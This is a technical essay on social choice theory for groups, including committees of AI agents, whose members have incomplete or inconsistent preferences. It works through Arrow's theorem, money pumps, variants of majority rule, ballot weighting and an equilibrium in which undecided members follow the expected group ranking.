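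Together with the oligarchy theorem, the condition implies that there can be only one oligarch. If there were two, they could rank all the options in opposite orders and veto each other on every pair. The group would then rank nothing, and neither end of its ranking would meet the condition. If members always have complete rankings, the single oligarch is a full dictator, whose strict preferences the group always adopts. If members may be undecided about everything, no rule meets the condition, because an undecided oligarch blocks every comparison.

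A developer who requires a consultation always to produce one best policy, or several equally good ones, thereby imposes the condition. This rules out sharing power among several oligarchs, even if the rest of the ranking is allowed to have gaps.

Asking only for a set of winners doesn't remove the vetoes either. Pini and colleagues studied rules that respect unanimity and drop a winner only if some member has lowered it in her ranking, assuming that members may be undecided but are never indifferent. Every such rule has a member who always gets at least one of her undominated options among the winners. The same is true of any rule under which every option can be the sole winner and no member can gain by misreporting. One rule of this kind makes every member's undominated options winners, which gives everyone this power but may exclude very little.

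### Members with inconsistent choices

Some members choose in ways that no ranking could produce. To include them, a rule can start from their choice functions, which record what each member would choose from every menu of options. Aizerman and Aleskerov studied such rules in 1986. *Arrowian social equilibrium* (Borah, Garg and Singh, 2021) credits them with establishing that groups of this kind can satisfy Arrow's other conditions. But Aizerman and Aleskerov allowed the group to choose nothing from some menus. This can easily happen under majority voting, for example when three members each pick a different policy.

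Which aggregation rules are possible depends on how consistent the choices must be. In *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, Kretz and Puppe (2025) allow members of a group to accept several options from a menu, and require the group's choices to be consistent in the same way as its members' choices. Whether the group accepts an option from a menu may depend only on which members accept that option from that menu, and gaining more support can never cause the group to reject it. If the members and the group must each choose the undominated options of some acyclic ranking, the only possible rule is dictatorship.

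The difficulty arises mainly when menus are merged. Suppose one member ranks x over y over z, another ranks z over y over x, and the group accepts any option that at least one of them would pick. It accepts y from {x, y} and from {y, z}, but not from {x, y, z}, where neither member picks y. No ranking could produce this, because if neither x nor z is better than y, then nothing on the full menu is better than y. Kretz and Puppe showed that with four or more options, requiring the group to accept from a combined menu any option it accepts from both of the original menus nearly brings back the dictator, since one member then determines the group's choice from every menu except the full one.

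If the group's choices need only be path independent, oligarchies become possible. Path independence means that narrowing part of a menu first does not change what the chooser finally accepts. An oligarchy accepts whatever at least one oligarch accepts, as in the example with two members. If the only requirement is that the group accept something, the group can also use a quota, accepting an option when a large enough share of members accept it. For a large group and a menu of three options, the quota can be at most about a third, because with a higher quota the group could accept nothing if it split into three equal camps, each accepting a different option.

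Sandroni (2014), in *The Consistency of Social and Individual Choices*, took another approach, in which a rule selects one member to choose for the group from each menu. Members need not satisfy full choice consistency, only a weaker condition called Weak WARP, which says that if someone picks x from {x, y} and also from some larger menu, they must not pick y from any menu in between. Sandroni later published this approach with Katz.

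Sandroni's example of a reasonable person who meets only the weaker condition is someone facing an attacker. She would rather use lethal force than be injured, and would rather be injured than hand over a large sum of money. If force and injury are the only options, she uses force, which the law permits in self-defence. If she can also pay, the law no longer permits force, so she accepts the injury. Adding the option to pay, which she doesn't take, changes her choice between the other two.

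His rule gives one member priority. Say that this is Lena and the other member is Ravi. Lena decides unless she picks an option that she passed over on some smaller menu, and Ravi picks one that she never passed over on a smaller menu. In that case, Ravi decides. Here is an example in which both of them choose inconsistently, modelled on one of Sandroni's:

| Menu | Lena's choice | Ravi's choice | Decider | Group's choice |
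|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | y | Lena | x |
| y, z | y | z | Lena | y |
| x, z | x | z | Lena | x |
| x, y, z | y | x | Ravi | x |

Lena picks y from the full menu, although she passed it over for x when only those two were available. Ravi picks x, which she never passed over, so his choice stands. The group's choices fit the ranking x over y over z, although neither member's choices fit any ranking. If Ravi had instead picked z from the full menu, Lena would have decided, and the group's choices would have been inconsistent in the same way as hers. Sandroni proved that under this rule the group satisfies Weak WARP whenever its members do, but the rule does not guarantee full consistency.

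The rule is also closer to dictatorship than it may seem. If Lena's choices are fully consistent, she decides everything, because she never picks an option she passed over on a smaller menu. Sandroni also proved that with at least four options, no such rule can give each member a menu that they always decide, if it must preserve Weak WARP and determine each menu's decider only from members' choices within that menu.

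A. Sandroni and A. Sandroni generalised the positive result in 2021. Borah and colleagues summarise it as follows: for almost any condition weaker than full choice consistency, if members' choices satisfy the condition, some rule gives the group choices that also satisfy it and meets Arrow's other requirements. Kretz and Puppe object that these rules are "almost" dictatorial. In a follow-up about strategic voting, *A Comment on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, Sandroni and Sandroni (2025) construct a rule under which one member decides the group's choice from every menu except the full one. A second member decides the choice from the full menu, within limits set by the first member's other choices, and nobody else has any influence. The rule is formally non-dictatorial, but few people would consider it a fair way to share power.

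In general, such rules do not give the group a ranking. Another rule in the 2025 paper lets one member choose from every pair of options and a second member choose from every larger menu. The group may then pick x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, so its choices don't settle whether it ranks x above y. A system that routes each decision to one of several AI agents can do this even if every agent is perfectly consistent. Requiring full choice consistency would restore a ranking, but Arrow's theorem would then apply again. *Consistency and social choice* (Basu Mallik and Bhattacharya, 2025) shows a related conflict for groups that must choose a single public good. No rule can simultaneously be consistent as options drop out, treat members alike, and always avoid options that are worse for everyone.

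### Acting on a ranking with gaps

A group whose ranking has gaps can still act by picking any undominated option. If the members of Condorcet's profile can also choose the made-up dose w, the undominated options are x, y and z. The group then needs something other than the ranking to choose among them, such as a lottery, a chairperson or a default.

The group might also defer the decision. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, following Gerasimou, allow a chooser to select nothing from a menu. Gerasimou interprets this as refusing or deferring, and some other mechanism may settle the choice later. But deferring is not always neutral. If a user asks an assistant for a safe dose while the group is undecided, giving no number amounts to following policy z.

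A single agent with several utility functions can also apply the unanimity rule to them, preferring x to y only if x scores at least as high as y on all of them and higher on at least one. Such an agent resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. Mira, who judges the policies by helpfulness and safety, is like a committee of two. Arguments about whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can act sensibly therefore also apply to groups that use the unanimity rule.

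### Money pumps and a reply

The main argument that such agents cannot act sensibly is a money pump. Suppose Mira, or a committee of two, scores three options as follows:

| Option | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ | 5 | 2 |
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 |

A⁺ is more helpful and safer than A, while B is less helpful than either but safer than both. The agent starts with A⁺. Someone offers to swap it for B, and the agent agrees because it does not prefer A⁺ to B. The same person then offers A for B, and the agent agrees for the same reason. It now has A, which it considers strictly worse than A⁺. It would pay a small fee to get A⁺ back, after which the sequence could begin again.

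The argument assumes that the agent accepts swaps about which it is undecided. But an agent with no preference between two options has no reason to accept a swap, even though, as the argument's defenders say, it has no reason to object to one.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) made this dispute prominent in AI safety. Researchers in the field had often written that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue strategies worse than others available to it if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. Money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions about how agents behave, and he thinks one of the assumptions in the argument for completeness is probably false. The question also matters for his POST agents, which have gaps in their preferences by design.

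Thornley replies to the money pump that an agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that swaps A⁺ for B has turned down A⁺, so it refuses a later offer of A, which is worse than A⁺. It ends up with B, which it does not regard as worse than A⁺.

If its preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, the agent can follow this policy indefinitely. Keeping its current option is always allowed, because it never holds anything worse than an option it has turned down. The policy also never stops it from accepting an improvement. If the better option were worse than something the agent had turned down earlier, its current option would be worse than that too, which the policy already rules out.

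The policy protects the agent from ending up with something worse than it gave up, but it makes the agent's choices depend on history. An agent offered A or B for the first time may take either, but one that has given up A⁺ for B has to refuse A. An observer who saw only the last offer might conclude that the agent prefers B to A.

A committee can also avoid the pump by changing course only when every member either prefers the change or is indifferent to it. The member who cares about helpfulness then vetoes the swap from A⁺ to B. Since every accepted swap leaves all members at least as well off, no series of swaps can leave the committee with an option that is worse for everyone. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker representing Wentworth cites theorems to the effect that a system acts like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. A committee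 with vetoes can meet that standard without a single utility function.

Letting each member veto any change can also make the committee miss improvements. Suppose it holds A and can reach A⁺ only by first swapping A for B. The helpfulness member vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps A, although both members prefer A⁺ to A. Even if the members know about the second swap in advance, the safety member will veto it once the committee has B, because it lowers safety from 5 to 2. To reach A⁺, the members would have to commit to both swaps at the outset. Thornley's policy, read literally, permits both swaps but doesn't require the agent to make them.

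A group also needs records to follow that policy, because its members have to know which options the group has turned down, including in decisions they took no part in. A group of AI agents that starts each session without a record of the last one could give up A⁺ for B in one session and B for A in the next. Each decision would be permissible on its own, but the group would end up with A, which all its members regard as worse than A⁺.

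## Majority rule when some voters are undecided

Majority rule gives nobody a veto, and a group using it can usually rank more options than one that needs unanimity. But when some members are undecided, the group has to decide what counts as a majority. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* recounts the political scientist Robert Dahl's observation that "majority rule" refers to a family of decision rules.

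### Simple and absolute majority

Under simple majority, the group prefers x to y if more members prefer x to y than y to x. Under absolute majority, more than half of all members, including the undecided, must prefer x to y. The two rules agree when everyone strictly ranks every pair. But suppose three members of a group of ten prefer policy y to policy x, one prefers x, and six are undecided. By simple majority y wins 3 to 1, while absolute majority leaves the pair unranked.

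The case for simple majority is strong when there are only two options. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) sets out Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that simple majority is then the only rule that treats voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts added support against an option, and ties only when a change in any single vote would break the tie. Absolute majority fails the last condition because, in the group of ten, a fourth supporter of y would still leave the pair unranked. Some groups keep the status quo in such cases, but then the rule no longer treats the options alike.

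May's theorem applies only to choices between two options. In the earlier example with three options, agent 1 ranked only x over y, agent 2 only y over z, and agent 3 only z over x. No two of these agents disagreed, but their pooled rankings formed a cycle.

| Vote | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Simple majority | Absolute majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | undecided | undecided | x wins 1 to 0 | unranked |
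| y against z | undecided | y | undecided | y wins 1 to 0 | unranked |
| z against x | undecided | undecided | z | z wins 1 to 0 | unranked |

Simple majority produces the same cycle. If the group starts with y and votes on one change at a time, it moves to x, then to z, then back to y. Each change has one supporter and no opponents. The agents have no opposed views to reconcile, yet any ranking of the three policies contradicts at least one agent's preference. Adding a thousand members who are undecided about everything would not break the cycle.

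Absolute majority ranks nothing here. It can also cycle, as it does in Condorcet's profile, where two members out of three support each step. Gaps make cycles less likely. Suppose the group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A member with transitive preferences can share at most two of these preferences, and only one if she has a gap or a tie among the three options, because holding two would commit her to a complete ranking. Each step needs the support of more than half the members, so members must share more than one and a half of the three preferences on average. An absolute-majority cycle over three options is therefore possible only if more than half the members rank all three. When most members have gaps, the group avoids such cycles but may rank very little.

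### Conditions that prevent cycles

Simple majority cycles only for some combinations of preferences, and economists have looked for patterns that rule cycles out. Miller shows that when members rank three options without ties, if x beats y and y beats z, then more members rank x over y over z than z over y over x. A cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x therefore needs at least one member with each of the rankings x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y. Cycles cannot occur if there is an option that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. Amartya Sen introduced this condition, called value restriction, in 1966.

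The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. The options lie along a line, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Of any three options, then, nobody ranks the middle one last. With an odd number of members, the majority ranking is transitive and puts the median member's favourite first. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that with an even number, only the strict part of the ranking has to be transitive. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the idea to ranking AI models, treating each performance metric as a voter. It breaks ties by a fixed rule, so each metric gives a complete ranking of the models.

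Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, added two conditions that also prevent cycles when rankings are complete:

- Limited agreement: among any three options there are two, say x and y, such that every member considers x at least as good as y.
- Extremal restriction: if anyone ranks x over y over z, then everyone who prefers z to x ranks z over y over x.

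Extremal restriction does not rule out majority cycles when preferences are incomplete. None of the three agents in the example ranks all three policies, so the condition holds trivially, yet simple majority rule still produces the cycle.

Limited agreement still prevents cycles if every member actually compares x with y and ranks x at least as high as y. Anyone who prefers y to z must then also prefer x to z, and anyone who prefers z to x must also prefer z to y. So if y beats z, x beats z as well, and since nobody prefers y to x, no cycle can form among the three options. When preferences are complete, the condition is equivalent to nobody preferring y to x. When they are incomplete, that second requirement is much weaker, and the three agents satisfy it for every pair.

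When preferences have gaps, single-peakedness also has a weak and a strong version. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, call a set of preferences possibly single-peaked if the gaps can be filled so that everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. The three agents meet this condition. With the policies on a line in the order x, y, z, their preferences could become x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over y over x, and y would beat both other policies. But these full rankings are hypothetical, and the votes the agents actually cast form a cycle. Filling in the gaps differently would reproduce Condorcet's profile.

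A few missing comparisons can be enough to produce a majority cycle. In an example that Fitzsimmons and Lackner take from Peter Fishburn, one voter ranks y over x over z, two rank z over y over x, and two put x first without ranking y against z. These preferences are possibly single-peaked, but x beats z by 3 to 2, z beats y by 2 to 1, and y beats x by 3 to 2.

Absolute majority rule still avoids cycles under this weak condition. Filling in the gaps in voters' rankings adds preferences and removes none, so every absolute majority in the actual votes remains a majority. If the completed rankings are single-peaked, their majorities contain no cycle, so the absolute majorities among them contain none either. In Fishburn's example, z beats y by 2 to 1, which is not an absolute majority of the five voters, so the cycle disappears.

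To protect simple majority, one could require the rankings to be single-peaked however the gaps are filled in. Fitzsimmons and Lackner consider this extremely restrictive. When rankings contain ties, it allows each voter at most one tie, between two favourites that are neighbours on the line. Pini and colleagues instead extended Sen's theorem to incomplete rankings by redefining value restriction. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, studied conditions that hold for a group on balance, even if some members violate them. They proved that one such condition is sufficient, but not necessary, for strict majority preferences to be transitive, and that this holds for quite general kinds of preference relation.

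Groups can't count on meeting the exact conditions. Fitzsimmons and Lackner tested 379 collections of rankings with ties and found that none was even possibly single-peaked. They attribute this to how one voter can break the pattern. Cycles may still be rare in such data, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a developer already knows the order of the options on the line, for example from permissive to restrictive, a computer can check the condition quickly. If the order is unknown and the rankings have gaps, the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Recent research such as *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) still defines every vote as a complete ranking.

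### How much an incomplete ballot should count

Simple majority gives equal weight to every stated preference. If one AI agent ranks a single pair of plans and another ranks ten pairs, including that one, it is not obvious that the two agents should count equally on the pair they share. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study rules that weight each preference only by how many pairs the voter ranks. A ballot can be any set of pairwise preferences without a cycle. Each rule selects the ranking, or the winner, for which the preferences that agree with it have the greatest total weight.

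When all ballots are complete, they are the same size, so the choice of weights makes no difference. The version that selects a ranking becomes the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, and the version that selects a winner becomes the Borda count. Both rules violate Arrow's condition on pairs.

Terzopoulou and Endriss show that even a very cautious form of majority rule requires constant weights. The group must follow the simple majority on a pair of options only if nobody compares either option with anything else, so that the pair cannot be part of a cycle. Suppose a preference on a long ballot counted for 10% less than one on a short ballot. If 51 agents with long ballots preferred x and 50 with short ballots preferred y, x would have the majority but would lose by 45.9 to 50. Any smaller difference in weight could still reverse the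 majority in a large enough group.

Worries about pacts between agents lead to a different answer. Suppose ten agents each rank a different pair, and the ten preferences form no cycle. The agents could agree to each report all ten. Under constant weights, each preference would then have ten supporters instead of one. If a preference on a ballot with k pairs has weight 1/k, each preference gets ten votes worth a tenth each, so the pact achieves nothing. Terzopoulou and Endriss proved that these are the only weights, up to a constant factor, that make such pacts pointless. The weights also work when each agent's ballot contains several pairs, as long as all the ballots are the same size.

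No weights guard against every pact. Suppose an agent with a preference on one pair makes a pact with an agent with preferences on two others, and both report all three. The weight of the first agent's preference falls from 1 to 2/3, while the weight of each of the second agent's preferences rises from 1/2 to 2/3. No weights can satisfy both the majority condition and the condition on pacts, so a designer has to choose between them.

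The choice of weights can determine the outcome of the three-agent cycle. Before any other preferences are added, the rankings x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y tie under either system, because each respects two of the three agents' preferences. Now suppose agent 1 also ranks nine pairs of unrelated plans. Constant weights leave the tie in place. Under weights of 1/k, agent 1's preference for x over y has a weight of only 1/10, so the group ranks y over z over x. Agent 1 loses because it reported more preferences, and it could have kept the tie by withholding the other nine.

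Shrinking weights therefore discourage collusion, but they also reward voters for saying less. They may suit AI agents that can easily exchange messages and form pacts. A developer consulting people who do not know one another has less reason to worry about pacts, and would find it hard to justify giving less weight to those who gave fuller answers.

When a question has a correct answer, the designer can base agents' weights on their accuracy. Terzopoulou describes a decision that depends on two independent premises, such as whether a colleague is excellent at her work and whether she is a good team player. In this setting, agents who judge only one premise are more accurate than agents who judge both. If the designer knows how accurate each group is, the best rule for finding the correct answer also weights agents by how many judgments they report.

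### Heitzig's rules for incomplete and cyclic preferences

The weighted rules exclude members whose own preferences are cyclic. Heitzig's rules can include these members, because the rules only count how many members prefer each of two options, find them equally good, or are undecided. He distinguishes ten kinds of majority, which differ mainly in which members count towards the total. Suppose five members of a group of eleven prefer x to y, three prefer y to x, one finds them equally good, and two are undecided.

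| Kind of majority | Members in the total | Share preferring x | Share if the two undecided members were indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | 5 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Relative | All except the undecided | 5 of 9 | 5 of 11 |
| Proportional | Only those who prefer x or y | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A proportional majority of more than half is the same as a simple majority. The absolute and proportional kinds treat indifferent and undecided members alike, which Heitzig counts against them. With a relative majority, the undecided leave the decision to others, while indifferent members make it harder for x to win. Two other kinds assume that the larger side wins over the indifferent or the undecided, which Heitzig finds questionable. (Whether undecided members have reason to follow the group is a separate matter.)

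His rules deal with cycles by comparing the strength of majorities. Suppose nine members have complete rankings: four rank x over y over z, two rank y over z over x, and three rank z over x over y. Then x beats y by 7 to 2, y beats z by 6 to 3, and z beats x by 5 to 4. If all three majorities count, every option passes the test, because each has a chain of majorities leading back to the option that beats it. If only majorities of six or more count, nothing beats x, and only x passes. If the threshold is seven, x and z pass. The rule accepts the options that pass at every threshold, so it accepts only x, in effect setting aside the weakest majority in the cycle.

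Heitzig proved that at least one option passes at every threshold, whatever the members' preferences, and that a computer can find the acceptable options in polynomial time. In the three-agent cycle, each majority includes everyone with a view on the pair, so the three majorities are equally strong and all three policies are acceptable.

Heitzig favours relative majorities, but they can give a very small vote the greatest strength. Suppose 50 agents rank only y and z, and prefer y by 35 to 15. Another 50 rank only z and x, and prefer z by 30 to 20. The group accepts only y. Then one more agent joins, who ranks only x and y, and prefers x. This 1-to-0 majority has a strength of 100%, compared with 70% for y over z and 60% for z over x. The three majorities now form a cycle. The majority for z over x is the weakest, so the group now accepts only x.

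Measuring strength as a share of all 101 agents would avoid this. None of the three majorities would then reach half, so the rule would also have to count objections from minorities, which Heitzig recommends when many members are undecided. The new agent's objection would be by far the weakest, and y would remain the only acceptable policy. Heitzig also considers a compromise that counts only members who strictly rank at least one pair of options on the menu, but he worries that whether a member counts could then depend on whether a single option is available.

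### Possible and necessary winners

The rules so far treat a gap as part of a member's opinion. If the member instead has a complete ranking but the group has recorded only part of it, the group can check how the missing answers might change the result. An option is a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of filling in the gaps, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them.

Suppose one member ranks x over y over z, another ranks y over x over z, and a third has reported only that she prefers x to z. The winner is the policy that beats each of the others by majority. Policy z cannot win, because all three members prefer x to z. Both x and y are possible winners, because the third member could prefer either. There is no necessary winner yet, but asking her which she prefers will produce one. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2007), in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference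 Aggregation*, use possible and necessary winners in this way to choose which questions to ask next.

Under majority rule, we can find these winners by counting alone, provided that nobody is indifferent. A necessary winner must win even if every missing preference goes against it, so x is a necessary winner exactly when, for each other option, an absolute majority already prefers x to it. A possible winner must win if every missing preference that could favour it does, so x is a possible winner exactly when, for each other option, fewer than half the members are known to prefer that option to x.

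Other voting rules make the task much harder. A member who has reported nothing about ten options could have any of 3,628,800 strict rankings, and the possibilities multiply with each such member. Terzopoulou and Endriss cite a result by Xia and Conitzer that deciding whether an option is a possible winner under the Borda count is NP-complete. Terzopoulou and Endriss's own rules for choosing a winner use the incomplete preferences as reported and run in polynomial time. Pini and colleagues showed in a 2007 paper that even approximating the sets of possible and necessary winners is hard in general, though voting rules with certain properties make it manageable.

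If the third member is undecided between x and y, the next question has no correct answer, and calling x a possible winner assumes a preference she does not have. The test for a necessary winner is still useful because it shows whether more than half the members prefer x to each rival. But it counts undecided members as potential opponents.

Counting only stated preferences can let an outcome win that could not win however the gaps were filled in. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example in which one member ranks x over y over z, while two others prefer z to x and x to y but have no preference between z and y. Under constant weights, the rankings z over x over y and x over y over z tie, because each agrees with five stated preferences. The only transitive way to fill in the gaps is for the two members to prefer z to y. The ranking z over x over y would then win outright, so x over y over z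 could not win.

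## An equilibrium in which the undecided follow the expected group choice

A group can leave gaps in its members' preferences open, ignore them, or work out how the members might fill them. An undecided member could also fill a gap herself by going along with the group, perhaps because she trusts the judgment of a crowd or likes to be on the winning side. But the group's choice itself depends on how its members vote. Borah and colleagues study Arrowian social equilibria, in which the undecided follow the group's ranking, and everyone's votes, including theirs, produce that same ranking.

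### Choosing in two stages

Members of such a group choose by what Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, call a rational shortlist method. The chooser always applies two criteria in the same order. She uses the first to eliminate any option that is worse than another on the menu, and the second to pick from the options that remain.

In one of their examples, an arbitrator has to choose among three allocations, a, b and c. Nobody is worse off under c than under a, and somebody is better off. No other pair compares in this way. The arbitrator considers a fairer than b and b fairer than c. Given all three, the arbitrator rules out a because of c, then picks b because it is fairer than c. Given only a and b, the arbitrator picks a, because only fairness ranks them. So removing c, which the arbitrator had not chosen, changes the choice from b to a and violates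 choice consistency. The choices from pairs also form a cycle: a over b, b over c, and c over a.

The procedure still rules out some behaviour. Manzini and Mariotti prove that it can explain someone's choices exactly when they meet two conditions. If she picks the same option from each of two menus, she must also pick it from the two menus combined. If she picks steak from a menu of only steak and fish, and still picks steak when many pizzas are added, she must not pick fish when only a few of those pizzas are added.

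Borah and colleagues make a member's own preferences the first criterion and the group's ranking the second. A member therefore never votes for an option if she prefers another one on the menu. She uses the group's ranking only to choose among her undominated options.

### The definition and two examples

Members' preferences may have any number of gaps but no cycles. An equilibrium specifies what each member and the group would choose from every menu of two or more options, and it has to meet three conditions:

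- Each member picks whichever of her undominated options the group ranks highest.
- The group chooses the option that more than half of all members pick, and every menu must have such an option.
- The group's choices satisfy choice consistency, so they follow a single ranking without gaps or ties.

The first condition also means that members are right about how the group ranks the options. (Mistaken expectations are a problem of their own.)

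Condorcet's profile has no equilibrium, because each of the three drug-dose policies gets one vote on the full menu. Now suppose that agent 1 still ranks z last but is undecided between x and y. Agent 2 ranks y over z over x, and agent 3 ranks z over x over y, as before. The group then has an equilibrium in which it ranks y over z over x:

| Menu | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
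| x, y | y (follows the group) | y | x | y |
| y, z | y | y | z | y |
| x, z | x | z | z | z |
| x, y, z | y (follows the group) | y | z | y |

Agent 1 votes for y over x because the group ranks y higher, and the group ranks y higher because agent 1 votes for it. The group could not have ranked x higher instead, because on the full menu x is undominated only for agent 1 and so can never get two votes there. The ranking in the table is the only equilibrium for this group, though other groups have several.

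Being undecided about one's lower choices does not help the group agree on a first choice. Suppose agent 1 instead prefers x to both other policies and is undecided between y and z. It still has only one undominated option on the full menu, so the three agents again vote for three different policies and there is no equilibrium.

Borah and colleagues also give an example with five agents and four options, plans a, b, c and d. Each agent ranks three of the plans and cannot compare the fourth with any of them. No three agents share a preference on any pair, so absolute majority rule on the stated preferences ranks no pair. The ranking c over b over d over a is still an equilibrium. The table shows the votes on the full menu and on each smaller menu left after the group's top choice is removed.

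| Agent | Own ranking | Cannot compare | Vote on a, b, c, d | Vote on a, b, d | Vote on a, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c, d | a | b | b | d |
| 2 | a, d, c | b | b | b | a |
| 3 | d, b, a | c | c | d | d |
| 4 | c, a, b | d | c | d | d |
| 5 | c, b, d | a | c | b | d |
| Group | | | c (3 of 5) | b (3 of 5) | d (4 of 5) |

Agent 2's choices form a cycle, so they look irrational from outside. It picks b over a and c over b because it follows the group, but it picks a over c because it prefers a. This is the reverse of Condorcet's cycle, since the group's choices are consistent and a member's are not.

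### How much indecision is enough

If everyone is undecided about everything, an equilibrium trivially exists, because any ranking supports itself. If nobody is undecided about anything, there may be none. Borah and colleagues ask how much indecision guarantees one. Their index for a member with u undominated options on a menu of k options is

(u − 1) / (k − 1),

which is 0 if she has a single undominated option and 1 if she prefers nothing on the menu to anything else. The group's indecisiveness on a menu is the average of this index over all n members.

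For odd n, their theorem states that an equilibrium exists if, on every menu of more than two options, the group's indecisiveness exceeds

(k⌊n/2⌋/n − 1) / (k − 1),

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. Both the index and the bound subtract 1 and divide by k − 1. Undoing these steps gives a simpler condition: the average number of undominated options per member must exceed k⌊n/2⌋/n.

For even n the same formula gives k/2, but the theorem also requires that, for every pair of options, at least one member has no preference between them. Without this condition, ten decided members could split five to five on a pair, and neither option would have an absolute majority.

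| Number of members | Average needed on a menu of 3 | Menu of 4 | Menu of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 1 | more than 1.33 | more than 3.33 |
| 5 | more than 1.2 | more than 1.6 | more than 4 |
| 101 | more than 1.49 | more than 1.98 | more than 4.95 |
| Any even number | more than 1.5 | more than 2 | more than 5 |

The bound cannot be lower in general. Borah and colleagues construct a group of five with four options in which each option is undominated for exactly two members. Summed across members, that makes eight undominated options, an average of exactly 1.6 per member, and no option can get three votes. On all four menus of three options, the same group averages 1.8, well above the required 1.2, so failure on a single menu is enough to prevent an equilibrium.

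The condition is mild for small committees with short menus. With three agents and three policies, it requires only that one agent have a second undominated option on the full menu. But in a large group, the average member must be unable to narrow a menu to much less than half its options.

A rough calculation suggests that many agents with gaps would fall short of this bound on long menus. Suppose each agent judges the options by two criteria, as Mira does with helpfulness and safety, and that the criteria rank the options independently of each other. The option in place j of the helpfulness ranking is undominated only if it is safer than all the options above it, which has a probability of 1/j. The expected number of undominated options among k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or 1.83 for three options, 2.08 for four and 2.93 for ten. This is above the bound for three and four options, even in a large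 group, but far below the bound of 4.95 for ten. If the agents' rankings are also independent of one another, each of the ten options will be undominated for about 29% of a large group, so none can win. With three independent criteria, the expected number for ten options is 5.06, just above the bound.

The theorem's condition is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. If all five members of a group have the same complete ranking, the average number of undominated options is 1 on every menu, so the condition fails, yet their shared ranking is an equilibrium. Real members usually agree about some things, which makes an equilibrium more likely.

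### Building the ranking from the top

To begin the proof, suppose that on some menu of k options, no option is undominated for more than half of the n members. Each option is then undominated for at most ⌊n/2⌋ members, so the members have at most k⌊n/2⌋ undominated options in total, an average of at most k⌊n/2⌋/n each. If the average is higher than that, some option on the menu must therefore be undominated for an absolute majority.

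The group's ranking starts with an option that is undominated for an absolute majority on the full menu. Second place goes to an option that is undominated for an absolute majority among the remaining options, and so on until one option is left. The counting argument shows that such an option exists at every step down to the last pair. On a pair, an odd number of members cannot split evenly, and with an even number the extra condition on undecided members prevents a tie.

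To show that the result is an equilibrium, let x be the highest-ranked option on any given menu. The other options on the menu rank lower, so they were all still available when x entered the ranking. At that point, more than half the members preferred none of the available options to x, so x is undominated for those members on this menu too. Because the group ranks x above everything else on the menu, all of those members pick x, and x wins.

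Borah and colleagues state the theorem only in terms of averages, but it follows from their proof that an equilibrium exists exactly when every menu has an option that is undominated for an absolute majority. The proof uses the averages only to ensure that such an option is available at each step. Without such an option, a menu can have no winner, because members vote only for undominated options.

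The exact condition is also easier to check. With ten options, testing the averages means checking all 968 menus of three or more options, while building the ranking takes at most nine steps. If every step succeeds, the ranking is an equilibrium. If a step fails, the menu at that step has no possible winner, so no equilibrium exists.

Forming a new preference can remove an equilibrium but cannot create one. When a member drops a preference, every option that was undominated for her stays undominated, so any ranking that was an equilibrium remains one. In the three-agent example, the group keeps its ranking if agent 1 comes to prefer y, but if agent 1 comes to prefer x, the group returns to Condorcet's profile and loses that ranking. A developer who gives agents more information to help them resolve their indecision may therefore lose a consistent group decision.

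### Which of Arrow's conditions gives way

Borah and colleagues say that the equilibrium respects Arrow's conditions because majority rule does. This is true of the votes that members cast. An option that everyone votes for wins, the group's choice from a pair depends only on the votes on that pair, and nobody is a dictator. But two of the conditions fail when applied to the preferences behind the votes.

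This method fails the requirement to accept any profile of preferences, since some profiles have no equilibrium. It also fails the condition that each pair is decided only by preferences over that pair. In the three-agent example, agent 1 is undecided between x and y, agent 2 prefers y, agent 3 prefers x, and the group ranks y above x. If agent 2 now ranks z over y over x, and agent 3 ranks x over z over y, no agent has changed its view of x against y. But x is now undominated on the full menu for two agents and y for only one, and the only equilibrium ranking is x over z over y. The group's ranking of x and y has therefore reversed because two agents changed where they rank z.

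So the equilibrium does not refute Arrow's theorem, and undecided members' votes carry information from one pair of options to another. This may not be a serious objection, since Holliday and Kelley's defence of letting a group's view of two options depend on how its members rank other options applies here too. But anyone who adopts this equilibrium to keep Arrow's condition on pairs has not kept it in the usual sense.

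Unanimity also gets weaker. The group still prefers x to y if every member does, but it can go against the only members who have a preference. Consider again the three agents who each rank a single pair: one prefers x to y, one y to z, and one z to x. Simple majority rule gave them a cycle. Here an equilibrium exists because each policy on the full menu is undominated for two of the three agents, and any of the six possible rankings is an equilibrium. If the ranking is x over y over z, the group ranks x above z, although one agent prefers z to x and no agent prefers x to z. The two agents who were undecided between x and z both voted for x because they expected x to win.

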